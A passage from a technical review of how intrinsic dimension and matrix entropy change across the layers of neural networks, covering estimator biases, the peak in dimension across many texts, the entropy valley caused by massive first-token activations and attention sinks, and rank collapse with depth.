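As ρ goes to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the constant log L becomes negligible. The left side then tends to the true dimension at y, and the right side to the true dimension at x. Continuity alone would not guarantee this. A space-filling curve maps a line segment continuously onto a whole square, but it stretches very short distances by factors with no upper limit.

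The argument concerns only the neighbourhood of a single point, so it holds even if each category of images lies on a separate surface. It therefore also applies to the early rise within single categories.

### Whether real networks meet the conditions

The doubtful component is self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. Each token's new vector is a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on the dot products between their vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation is not Lipschitz.

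The proof is easiest to follow when every token is a single number. The output for token i is then a weighted average of x₁, …, x_N, with the weight on xⱼ proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ) for some constant a. If xᵢ is zero, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain mean. Moving xᵢ slightly away from zero shifts weight towards the tokens at one end of the range, and the output changes at the rate a·Var(x) + 1/N. The variance is about 1 if the other tokens are spread around ±1, and about 10,000 if they are spread around ±100. Since the variance has no upper limit, no single L bounds this rate for all inputs.

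This weakens the argument only slightly. Kim and colleagues note that self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes bounds on the constant that grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes the restriction to bounded inputs as unimportant in practice, because the set of real inputs is finite. The proof needs even less, only a finite constant in some neighbourhood of x, because it uses only balls that shrink towards x. It therefore also covers most of the discontinuous operations that Schulte and Rügamer list as exceptions, such as rounding, as long as inputs almost never fall exactly on a boundary between two outcomes.

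A larger gap is that the theorem compares the complete outputs of successive layers, while researchers studying transformers usually keep only one vector per input. For vision transformers, Schulte and Rügamer kept the vector of the class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. This vector starts out the same for every image, so its dimension across images is zero. It begins to differ between images only when attention mixes in information from the patches, so its true dimension can rise with depth. The theorem still limits that dimension to the true dimension of the full image, but a rising class-token profile does not contradict it. A rising profile in convolutional networks still does, because those estimates came from the complete output of each measured layer.

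### Text has a true dimension of zero

Schulte and Rügamer also show that the true dimension of a language model's representations is zero at every layer, although the estimates for these models rise and fall. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts of finite length are countable, and so are the vectors they produce at any layer. If a vector occurs with probability c greater than zero, every ball of radius r around it has a probability of at least c, however small r is. The ratio log c / log r goes to zero as r does, so the dimension at that vector is zero.

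They do not extend this result to images. A stored photograph also takes one of finitely many values, but they regard this as a technical approximation to continuously varying light, and there is no such continuum between two words. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the true dimension of an image set depend on an idealisation, because the same proof gives a dimension of zero when applied to the files that a network actually receives.

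The result for text is correct, but it applies only at distances smaller than any experiment reaches. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, so a sample of 10,000 prompts cannot show whether the possible vectors form a continuum or a set of separate points very close together.

### A strip that looks like a line

The best reply to Schulte and Rügamer starts from the same point, which is that an estimator working with a finite sample can only describe how the data vary at the distances between sampled points. A direction in which the data vary by much less than those distances has almost no effect on the estimate. If a layer stretches the data in that direction, the estimate rises even though the layer hasn't added a dimension.

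Suppose 100 points lie at random in a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Their true dimension is 2. The average gap between consecutive points along the strip is 0.01, a hundred times the width, so the distances between neighbours depend almost entirely on their positions along the strip. For about half of the points, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first. This is the proportion the TwoNN law gives for a line, so the estimated dimension is close to 1.

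If a layer multiplies the short side by 10,000, a linear map with L = 10,000, the strip becomes a square. The share of points whose second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first drops to about a quarter, and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension stays 2 throughout. Without the stretch, an estimator could detect the width only if neighbouring points were closer together than 0.0001, which takes well over 10,000 points.

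The example also shows where the proof stops applying to samples. The proof guarantees only that a ball of radius ρ = 0.01 in the strip maps into a ball of radius Lρ = 100. The larger ball contains the whole square, so the inequality holds trivially and does not limit an estimate made at this scale. It limits estimates only at distances far smaller than those in the sample.

Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. One can always draw a curve through all the points, and one cannot tell from the data whether they came from that curve or a wider surface. Ansuini and colleagues (2019) likewise wrote that the dimension of real data "always depends on the scale of distances" at which one measures it. In their explanation of the early rise, as with the strip, a few long directions hide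 many short ones until the early layers even them out. They tested this explanation by adding random brightness to images of digits.

The theorem therefore holds for the true dimension, and the early rise is not an increase in it. But the estimate can still rise because of a real change in the geometry, when a layer stretches the data along directions where it was too thin to affect the estimate at the scale of the sample. Such a rise doesn't show that those directions hold anything useful, since a layer can amplify noise in the same way.

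### How far the estimates miss

Schulte and Rügamer tested the estimators on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension, with 20 repeats for each dimension. The TwoNN and MLE estimates both fell further below the true dimension as it grew, and changing the number of neighbours did not fix this for the MLE. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in spaces of different widths made little difference, so the underestimation comes from the dimension of the data, not the number of coordinates.

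This happens because neighbours are far apart in high dimension. A ball of radius r at the centre of a d-dimensional unit ball holds a fraction rᵈ of its volume, so it needs a radius of (1/5,000)^(1/d) to hold one point in 5,000. That radius is 0.014 in two dimensions but 0.84 in 50, so even the nearest neighbours of a central point are most of the way to the edge of the cloud, and the assumption of constant density must hold over nearly the whole cloud. The boundary makes this worse because, as Binnie and colleagues explain, points near it lack neighbours on one side, and in high dimension almost all of a ball's volume is near its boundary. In 50 dimensions, 99.5% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius.

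A small distortion in the distance ratios can also change the estimate a great deal, because the ratios are close to 1 in high dimensions. Under the TwoNN law, the median ratio of the second to the first neighbour distance is 2^(1/d), which is 1.072 in ten dimensions, 1.014 in 50 and 1.007 in 100.

Estimates can also be too high. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* compares methods on spheres of known dimension in an 11-dimensional space, with 2,500 points and random noise in all 11 coordinates. The columns give the true dimension and the standard deviation of the noise.

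| Estimator | 6, no noise | 6, noise 0.01 | 6, noise 0.1 | 10, no noise | 10, noise 0.01 | 10, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5.85 | 8.58 | 10.23 | 9.40 | 9.82 | 10.51 |
| Gride | 5.86 | 8.60 | 10.29 | 9.40 | 9.77 | 10.48 |
| MLE | 5.89 | 5.92 | 8.04 | 9.26 | 9.25 | 9.61 |

Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates of dimension were common, even without noise, when the data were rotation matrices, which form a curved surface without an edge. They warn that the usual underestimation may come partly from testing on balls, cubes and spheres. A high estimate for a hidden layer may therefore be higher than the true dimension.

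Underestimation alone does not explain the early rise. On balls, the estimates are too low but still increase with the true dimension, so if every layer had the same bias, the estimates would rank the layers correctly. Since the theorem shows that the ranking is wrong, the bias must depend on the shape of the cloud, which changes from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues found that the rise and fall persisted with an estimator that corrects for finite samples, which supports this explanation.

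Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum standard for future estimators, that estimates should not increase across Lipschitz layers. To meet this standard with 100 points, an estimator would have to return 2 for the strip, which would be hard to do without also returning 2 for a line with a trace of noise.

### What the estimates follow

Schulte and Rügamer investigated what drives the estimates by running 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and taking the last token's vector at every layer. They applied Gride at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

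The distances between neighbours grew with depth. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios between their distances towards 1 and raised the estimates. In later layers, the far neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little. The width cannot explain these changes in the estimates, because it stays at 4,096 throughout each model. The angles between vectors cannot explain them either, because the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

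The vectors' lengths grew along a similar curve, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely cause of the pattern. But expansion alone cannot explain it, because doubling every vector's length also doubles every distance, leaving the ratios and the estimate unchanged. The ratios shrink only if the distances grow by similar absolute amounts. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 12, a ratio of 1.2. If both distances grow by 30, the ratio falls to 1.05. If all points had these ratios, the estimate would rise from 5.5 to about 20.

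Distances grow in this way when each point receives its own displacement in many new directions. Schulte and Rügamer similarly suggest that, to predict the next word, the model adds the context of each prompt to that prompt's last vector, which moves the prompts apart. Their results for convolutional networks are also evidence against vector length as a general cause, because the vectors tended to get shorter with depth but the dimension estimates still rose in the early layers.

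Their most informative comparison is with matrix entropy, which they computed after subtracting the mean. The entropy curve had nearly the same shape as the estimated-dimension curve in the language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly the variance is spread across linear directions, and recommend reporting entropy alongside the estimates.

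The reply based on scale predicts the same thing. In the strip, almost all of the variance lies along one direction, and the exponential of matrix entropy is almost exactly 1. After the stretch it is 2, matching the dimension estimate. The theorem does not limit entropy, so entropy can rise without contradicting it. On this point the two sides agree about what the early layers do and differ mainly over whether to call the result an increase in dimension.

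Still, entropy and estimated dimension can both rise and then fall with depth even if different processes produce the two curves. Ansuini and colleagues' Gaussian imitation of VGG-16's last hidden layer had the same entropy as the real activations but a far higher estimated dimension. Entropy may account for much of the shape of a dimension profile, but it does not determine how high the estimates are. A more direct test would be to equalise the variances of the input and check whether the early rise disappears.

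### Nouns, prepositions and the number of distinct words

If the estimate depends on scale, it also depends on which points happen to be neighbours. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show how much this can matter. They measured the last token's vector in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model, for Wikipedia passages that ended in a chosen word. With 10,000 passages for each word class, nouns had a clearly higher estimated dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. This difference may reflect which points were neighbours rather than nouns having richer meanings.

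But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension across the layers.

Counting neighbours shows why the number of different final words matters. Suppose N passages end in n different words, each equally common, so that m = N/n passages end in each word. Suppose also that vectors for the same word lie closer to each other than to vectors for other words. Gride uses the ratio of the distances from a point to its k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours. Each point shares its word with m − 1 other points.

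- If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can be the same word as the point itself. The estimate then describes how one word's vector varies with context.
- If k is at least m but k/2 is smaller than m, the farther neighbour must be a different word, while the nearer one can still be the same.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must be different words, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to each other.

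The switch begins at k = m. Since m = N/n, this happens when the number of different words is

n = N/k

For the comparison of nouns and prepositions, k was 128, so the switch comes at about 78 words. The original noun sample had far more words than this and the preposition sample had fewer, so the noun estimate described the arrangement of many nouns, while the preposition estimate mostly described the contexts of single prepositions. With 25 words in each sample, both estimates describe contexts. The reversal shows only that a given preposition's vector varies in more directions from passage to passage than a given noun's, not that prepositions are more complex than nouns.

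Osman and colleagues tested the formula with 11 sets of 10,000 passages, ranging from one noun repeated throughout to 10,000 different nouns, and with six values of k from 16 to 512. Plotted against k/m, the estimates for all six values of k fell on nearly the same curve and rose where the formula predicts. The switch also appeared with the MLE, with other word classes and in seven more models. Below the switch, the estimates fell as words were added, while above it they rose and then levelled off. At k = 512, at least 99.4% of a point's neighbours represent a different word from it if there are 2,500 nouns, and at least 99.8% if there are 5,000, so adding words changes little.

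Only half of the derivation follows from counting alone. Once k reaches m, some neighbours must be different words. For smaller k, the neighbours are all the same word only if the vectors cluster by word, and how much they do so varies with depth. Osman and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers, nearly all of the m − 1 nearest neighbours of each point were the same word as the point. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the sets with the most words.

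### Comparing one layer with another

This is a problem for dimension profiles even when every layer uses the same passages and the same value of k. If the clusters loosen with depth, the estimate describes the contexts of single words in an early layer but a mixture of words in a late one. In the sets closest to the switch, the estimate started among the low values and rose to the high ones by the final layers, with a sharp extra peak that Osman and colleagues attribute to the switch itself. The broader peak in the middle of the model appeared at every scale, with both few and many words, so the switch cannot be its cause.

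Comparisons between layers are most reliable when they use the same inputs, give the same result over a range of k, and include a check of which points are neighbours. If the dimension still rises under these conditions, then at the distances in the sample, the points vary in more directions than before or vary more evenly across the same directions. The second explanation is more likely if entropy rises as well.

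Falling estimates need the same care, although the theorem allows the true dimension to fall. A layer that multiplies one side of a square by zero removes a dimension. Multiplying that side by 0.0001 instead turns the square back into the strip, which is still two-dimensional. With 100 points, the estimate drops to about 1 in both cases. A later layer can stretch the strip back out, but it can't recover a side that was multiplied by zero.

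## Peaks and valleys across the layers of language models

Some studies of language models find that dimension peaks in the middle layers, while others find a valley there, with dimension falling very low. Both findings are correct and can hold in the same layers of the same model. Researchers find the peak when they take one vector from each of many texts and estimate the dimension of that set. The valley appears when they compute the matrix entropy of all the token vectors in a single text. One vector with a very large norm can push this entropy close to zero.

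### The peak across many texts

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) extended the study of dimension profiles from image classifiers to transformers. Besides Image GPT, they examined ESM-2, a family of protein models trained to fill in hidden amino acids. They averaged each protein's token vectors into one vector and ran TwoNN on about 25,000 proteins. In the first third of the network, the estimated dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers and rose again near the output. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the last rise to the training task, which requires the model to recover individual amino acids.

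Related proteins lay closest together in the layers where the estimated dimension was low. With close relatives excluded, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours in those layers shared its distant ancestry, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. A preliminary test on language gave a similar result. In Llama 2 70B, the estimated dimension for sentences labelled as positive or negative had three peaks and two minima, and neighbouring sentences shared a label most often at the first minimum.

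Cheng and colleagues compared OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral in versions with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took five samples of short sequences from each of novels, Wikipedia and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, code, books and research papers), and used Gride to estimate the dimension of the last-token vectors.

The estimates were in the tens. In four of the models, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the output, which was lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. Results for Pythia and OPT were very similar with sequences of 128 tokens instead of 20. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) also reports low estimates, at 1–3% of the width, in six models with at most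 1.5 billion parameters. But it likens their profile to an hourglass, so some small models may lack the middle peak.

Two controls connect the peak to language processing by showing that it depends on both coherent text and trained weights. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each source before cutting it into sequences, the estimated dimension stayed low in every layer. The vocabulary effect that Osman and colleagues found cannot explain this difference, because shuffling preserves word frequencies and so leaves the last words about as varied as before. The second control used saved copies of Pythia from different points in training. There was no peak at the start, but the estimates grew and the profile became more peaked as training went on.

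### What the peak layers contain

To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues took each text's nearest neighbour in one layer and checked where that neighbour ranked by distance from the text in another layer. They scaled the average rank so that 0 means the neighbours are the same and 1 means they are unrelated. Texts that were neighbours at the peak were mostly not neighbours at the input, but texts had similar neighbours in the peak layers of different models.

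They also trained small classifiers on each frozen layer. Classifiers on the early layers could recover a sentence's length and tell which of 1,000 words it contained, but accuracy on both tasks had fallen by the peak. Three other tasks required detecting two adjacent words in the wrong order, two clauses in the wrong order, or a random word in place of a noun or verb. Accuracy on these rose and came close to its maximum within the peak. The performance of linear probes for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there.

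OPT provides the best evidence that these changes occur with the peak rather than at a certain depth. Its peak came about ten layers later than in the other models, and its classifiers also reached their best accuracy later. But in most models, accuracy stayed high after the peak while the estimated dimension fell. The information can therefore stay readable without a high dimension, even if the layers that first extract it have one.

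This seems to conflict with Valeriani and colleagues, who found the most meaningful representations at the minimum after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may explain part of the difference, because the earlier study averaged token vectors and judged a layer by its nearest neighbours. The use of nearest neighbours matters a good deal. If a label shifts a vector by +1 or −1 along one direction, while 30 other directions vary independently with variance 1, a linear classifier can read the label without error. But the average squared distance is 60 between texts with the same label and 64 between texts with different labels, so the nearest neighbours barely reflect the label. If only five other directions vary, the distances are 10 and 14, and the neighbours reflect the label much better. A trained classifier can therefore succeed at the peak even though neighbours share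 labels most often at the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the peak is related to how well a model predicts text. They measured prediction by surprisal, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Models with an earlier peak had lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but less reliably (−0.46, p = 0.09).

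Each correlation uses 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three sources of text. The points are not independent, because a given model's peak begins at nearly the same layer for all three sources. The evidence about onset is therefore close to a comparison of five models, and with five independent points only a perfect ordering would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. OPT's late peak alone could account for much of the trend. The models also differ in training data and design, so the correlation gives little reason to think that moving the peak earlier would improve a model.

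### The valley within one text

Skean and colleagues computed the matrix entropy of the tokens within each prompt. In Pythia, which predicts each token from those before it, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. In BERT, where every token can draw on the whole text, it stayed high throughout. In Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, it varied less across layers than in Pythia.

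The valley in entropy at the middle layers was deeper in larger Pythia models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It also deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. Prompts with many repeated tokens lowered the entropy of the middle layers further. Among five vision transformers, only AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, had a valley. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next item in a sequence leads a network to discard detail in its middle layers and keep what matters, which they describe as an information bottleneck.

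One of their measurements suggested a more specific cause. Each transformer layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The layer adds the output of each step to the token's existing vector. The outputs showed only mild compression. The large drop in entropy appeared after the addition, so it had to do with the running total that each token carries from layer to layer.

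Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. They ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 400 million to 8 billion parameters and recorded the length, or norm, of this token's vector at every layer. The norm grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first five layers. Such extreme values are known as massive activations. The entropy fell at the same layers, and layer-to-layer changes in norm and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

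### How one vector lowers the entropy

Their theorem explains why entropy must fall when one vector is so long. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors x₀, x₁, and so on, without subtracting the mean. Write M for the squared length of x₀ and R for the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀, the alignment of the other tokens with the first is

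α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ, with i running over all tokens except the first

It is 0 when the other vectors are all perpendicular to x₀ and 1 when they all lie along the same line as x₀. The theorem states that the largest singular value of X satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof uses the fact that σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any single direction. Projecting onto the direction of x₀ gives M from the first token and ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ from each of the others, for a total of M + αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

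All the squared singular values together add up to M + R. With c = M/R, the largest one therefore has a share of at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

For a given p, the entropy is greatest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other r − 1 singular values, where r is the rank of X. This gives the bound

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

which holds as long as p is at least 1/r. Take c = 1,000, α = 0 and r = 100. Then p is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, and the three terms are 0.0010, 0.0069 and 0.0046. The entropy is at most 0.0125 nats, or 0.018 bits, while 100 equal directions would give 4.6 nats. Its exponential is 1.013, so by this measure the whole text occupies barely more than one direction, even though the other tokens may vary equally in 99.

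The ratio c compares the squared length of the first token's vector with the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors, so it depends on the number of tokens in the text. The table gives the bound for a text of 1,024 tokens in which the other tokens' vectors all have the same length and are perpendicular to the first token's vector, and the rank is again 100.

| Length of the first vector relative to the others | c | Upper limit on the exponential of entropy |
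|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.098 | 89 |
| 100 times | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 times | 978 | 1.01 |

The valley can therefore appear within a layer or two, once the first token's vector is long enough. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the measured entropy nearly equalled the bound in the middle layers of the smallest Pythia model they tested. This compression differs from rank collapse, in which attention pulls all the tokens' vectors towards a common direction, because it can happen without any change in the other tokens' vectors.

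Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing only the first layer's feed-forward output for the first token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy remained near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in more than one stage, and the researchers had to intervene at several layers to remove the valley entirely.

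The size of the recovery is hard to interpret because the paper describes these values both as bits and as normalised entropy. If they are fractions of the maximum, then for a matrix of rank 100, 0.5 corresponds to ten equal directions and 0.02 to 1.1. If they are bits, 0.5 corresponds to 1.4 directions and 0.02 to 1.01. The intervention removes most of the drop on either reading, but the tokens are spread widely after the intervention only if the values are normalised.

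### What the valley says about information

The entropy of the middle layers is a poor measure of how much information they hold about the text, because the first token's vector determines it. Later tokens cannot affect that vector, so if every text starts with the same marker, then at each layer the vector is the same for every text and carries no information about what follows.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar result in Qwen3-4B, which has no fixed marker, so the first token is the first piece of the text. That token's vector became massive at the seventh layer. From then on, it pointed in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks and changed little from layer to layer. They traced the growth to that layer's feed-forward step and the normalisation before it. The normalisation's learned weights amplify the first token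 far more than the rest.

The first token would still be an outlier after subtracting the mean. If the other tokens are perpendicular to it, centring a text of T tokens leaves a fraction 1 − 1/T of its squared length, which is 99.9% for 1,024 tokens. Dropping the first token from the calculation would show more directly how the remaining tokens are spread.

Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would also help, and would better match how the network uses them. The attention and feed-forward steps receive normalised vectors, so a token whose vector is 1,000 times longer than the others does not enter those steps 1,000 times larger. Learned weights then adjust individual coordinates, which can restore some of the difference but usually far from all of it. The very low entropy is a property of the running totals before normalisation.

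The massive vector does affect attention. In the middle layers, many attention heads, the parallel units that decide which tokens to combine, place most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In Llama 3 8B, at least 85% of heads in the affected layers met the threshold Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used for this pattern, and none did after the intervention. A head passes on almost nothing from the first token, so attending to it leaves the other tokens almost unchanged. The valley therefore indicates that attention is mixing the tokens less, and each token could still keep all its information.

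### The peak inside a single text

The choice of points alone does not explain the contradiction, because not every measure shows a valley within a single text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) took 2,244 texts from the Pile, cut each to 1,024 tokens and applied Gride to all the token vectors of one text at a time. In Llama 3 8B, the average estimate peaked in the early to middle layers, and examples from Mistral and Pythia looked similar. The estimates were around ten, compared with around 40 for clouds of last tokens from many texts.

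Gride shows no collapse because it depends on distances to near neighbours. The first token is one of 1,024 points, and it is too far from the others to be a near neighbour of any of them. It affects only its own distance ratio, which is close to 1, and this shifts Gride's estimate by about 0.1%, whereas the same point can determine almost the entire entropy.

Changing the measure alone does not produce a valley either. In Schulte and Rügamer's clouds of last-token vectors, matrix entropy followed the estimated dimension. These clouds exclude the first tokens, whose activations are massive.

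| Cloud of points | Neighbour-based estimate | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of many texts | Peak (Cheng and colleagues) | Rise and slight fall (Schulte and Rügamer) |
| All tokens of one text | Peak (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Valley (Skean and colleagues) |

The valley appears only when the point cloud includes the first token and the measure weights points by their squared length. The valley and the peak can occur in the same layers. In Llama 3 8B, the length of the first token's vector becomes massive at the first layer and stays so through almost the whole network, including the layers where Cheng and colleagues found the peak.

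Gride's estimate still depends on the choice of points. Shuffling the tokens of each text lowers the estimated dimension across many texts, but Viswanathan and colleagues found that it raises the estimate within a single text. They confirmed the reversal in Llama 3 8B by making both comparisons on the same collection. Replacing only 10% of the words in a text with random ones also raised the estimate within it. They say intact text has a lower dimension because tokens with shared meaning spread in fewer directions. This does not explain why shuffled texts, which should have less meaning in common, have a lower dimension when compared with each other. Perhaps coherence ties the tokens of one text to a common subject but also gives the model more ways to tell that text from others.

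The relationship between dimension and prediction also differs in direction across comparisons. Within OPT, texts with a higher estimated dimension were harder to predict, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between dimension and surprisal. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker correlation with the opposite sign, but they compared different models and sources of text rather than individual texts in one model. A high dimension can therefore accompany either a better model or a harder text.

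Viswanathan and colleagues offer an argument for the link between dimension and harder texts. If a model chooses among D possible next tokens, and every set of probabilities for them is equally likely, the expected entropy of its prediction is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D. This is 1.9 nats for ten options and 2.6 for twenty, so more freedom in the outputs means more uncertainty on average. The argument applies directly only to the last layer, but Viswanathan and colleagues extend it to earlier layers by noting that texts with a high dimension in one layer tend to have a high dimension in the last layer too.

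### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the valley to divide a language model's layers into three stages. In the first, which covers up to 20% of the layers, attention spreads broadly and mixes information between tokens. The second begins when the massive activation appears and lasts until about 85% of the depth. During this stage, entropy is low and attention sinks allow very little mixing. In the third, the other tokens' vectors have grown enough that the first token's vector is less than ten times as long, so entropy recovers. Many attention heads now focus on the current token or the one before it, which the researchers interpret as refining the prediction.

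Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues support this account with tests of individual layers. When they applied the model's own output step to intermediate layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed nearly flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply. Linear probes trained on the same questions did best between 25% and 75% of the depth. They conclude that classification benefits from compression, while generating text also requires the last stage.

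The first test could miss answers that middle layers hold in a form the output step cannot decode. Repeating the test in three models with a trained translation for each layer gave much the same results, so the timing seems sound, at least for these tasks.

The evidence that compression itself helps classification is weaker. Skean and colleagues found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly all of 32 tasks that use a layer's vectors to classify, group or rank texts. This was true even of BERT, which has no valley, so a middle layer can be the most useful one without a collapse in entropy. AIM is evidence for a connection, since it was the only vision transformer in their comparison with both a valley and its best accuracy in the middle. However, a common cause, such as training to predict the next item, would explain this equally well.

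The massive vector also has no obvious way to improve a classifier. If each text is represented by the average of its token vectors, and the first token's vector is the same for every text, that vector adds the same constant to each average, which a linear classifier can cancel. Repeating the probes with the massive activation removed would test the claim more directly than comparing layers.

The lengths of the stages also vary between models. The mixing stage lasts for only one layer in some models, and Llama 3 8B is in the compressed stage for nearly its whole depth. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance in vector length by shrinking the other tokens' vectors, since its first token's vector is already long at the input. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report cases in which attention sinks persisted after the compression had disappeared.

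*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) supports the entropy profile but does not settle how to interpret it. The study computed matrix entropy for two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. In both, entropy started high, dropped and rose again, with peaks near layers 27 and 28. The study looked for useful layers where entropy is high, contrary to the idea that compressed layers are the most useful. The first layer of the Llama model also had high entropy, so the study had to restrict its choice to the second half of the network.

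To test whether the rigid first token hurts performance, Shi and colleagues masked some of its coordinates before attention, starting at the layer where the massive activation appears. This raised the scores of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points without further training. It also weakened the attention sinks without removing them. They conclude that the sinks are useful but stronger than necessary, though gains this small could have other explanations.

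## Why depth alone destroys rank, and what prevents it

Every network starts training with random weights, and a long stack of random layers tends to squeeze whatever passes through it onto a few directions. Modern architectures contain several parts that limit this squeezing, although engineers introduced most of them for other reasons. The squeezing can affect three different objects, and a remedy for one need not help the others:

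- The representations of different inputs at one layer. When they collapse, different photographs produce nearly the same vector, up to scale.
- The tokens of one sequence. When they collapse, every word of a text has nearly the same vector.
- The input-output Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. When it collapses, small changes to an input affect the output along only a few directions.

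### Products of matrices

In a network without nonlinear steps, the representations of a set of inputs X at layer l are the product X·W₁·W₂⋯W_l. Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Rank Learning by Design*, state the bound that follows from linear algebra:

rank(X·W₁⋯W_l) ≤ min{rank(X), rank(W₁), …, rank(W_l)}

In a linear network, later layers cannot restore a direction that one layer removes. A ReLU, however, can raise the rank of a representation. For example, the weights (1, −1) map the inputs 1 and −1 to the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have rank 1, but after the ReLU the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2. Directions lost from the Jacobian of a ReLU network still cannot return, because each ReLU enters it as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones.

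Rank collapse often means that the smaller singular values become negligible while the exact rank stays the same. A product of square random Gaussian matrices, for example, still has full rank. But if the second-largest singular value shrinks by 10% relative to the largest at each layer, only 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, point out that in products of random Gaussian matrices the gap between these two values grows exponentially with the number of matrices. A matrix could in principle raise the effective rank by stretching the directions that another shrank, but independent random matrices don't tend to do this.

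### Different inputs become alike

A very wide random layer without a ReLU preserves the angles between inputs, which is why Ansuini and colleagues compared random layers to rotations. The ReLU changes the angles. At a random unit, two perpendicular inputs of equal length produce independent Gaussian values, which we can scale to variance 1. After the ReLU neither value is negative, so both have a positive mean, 1/√(2π), and the mean of their product is 1/(2π). The mean square of each is 1/2, so the cosine of the angle between the two vectors rises from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32.

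For two inputs at any angle θ, Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the cosine after one infinitely wide layer as

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ] / π

If the cosine starts at 0, it rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The recursion's only fixed point for such inputs is a cosine of 1, where all inputs point the same way.

Whether this counts as a loss of dimension depends on centring. The table shows the participation ratio at each depth for the recursion applied to 100 mutually perpendicular inputs.

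| Layers | Cosine between any two inputs | Participation ratio, not centred | Participation ratio, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 9.1 | 99 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 4.0 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.7 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 99 |

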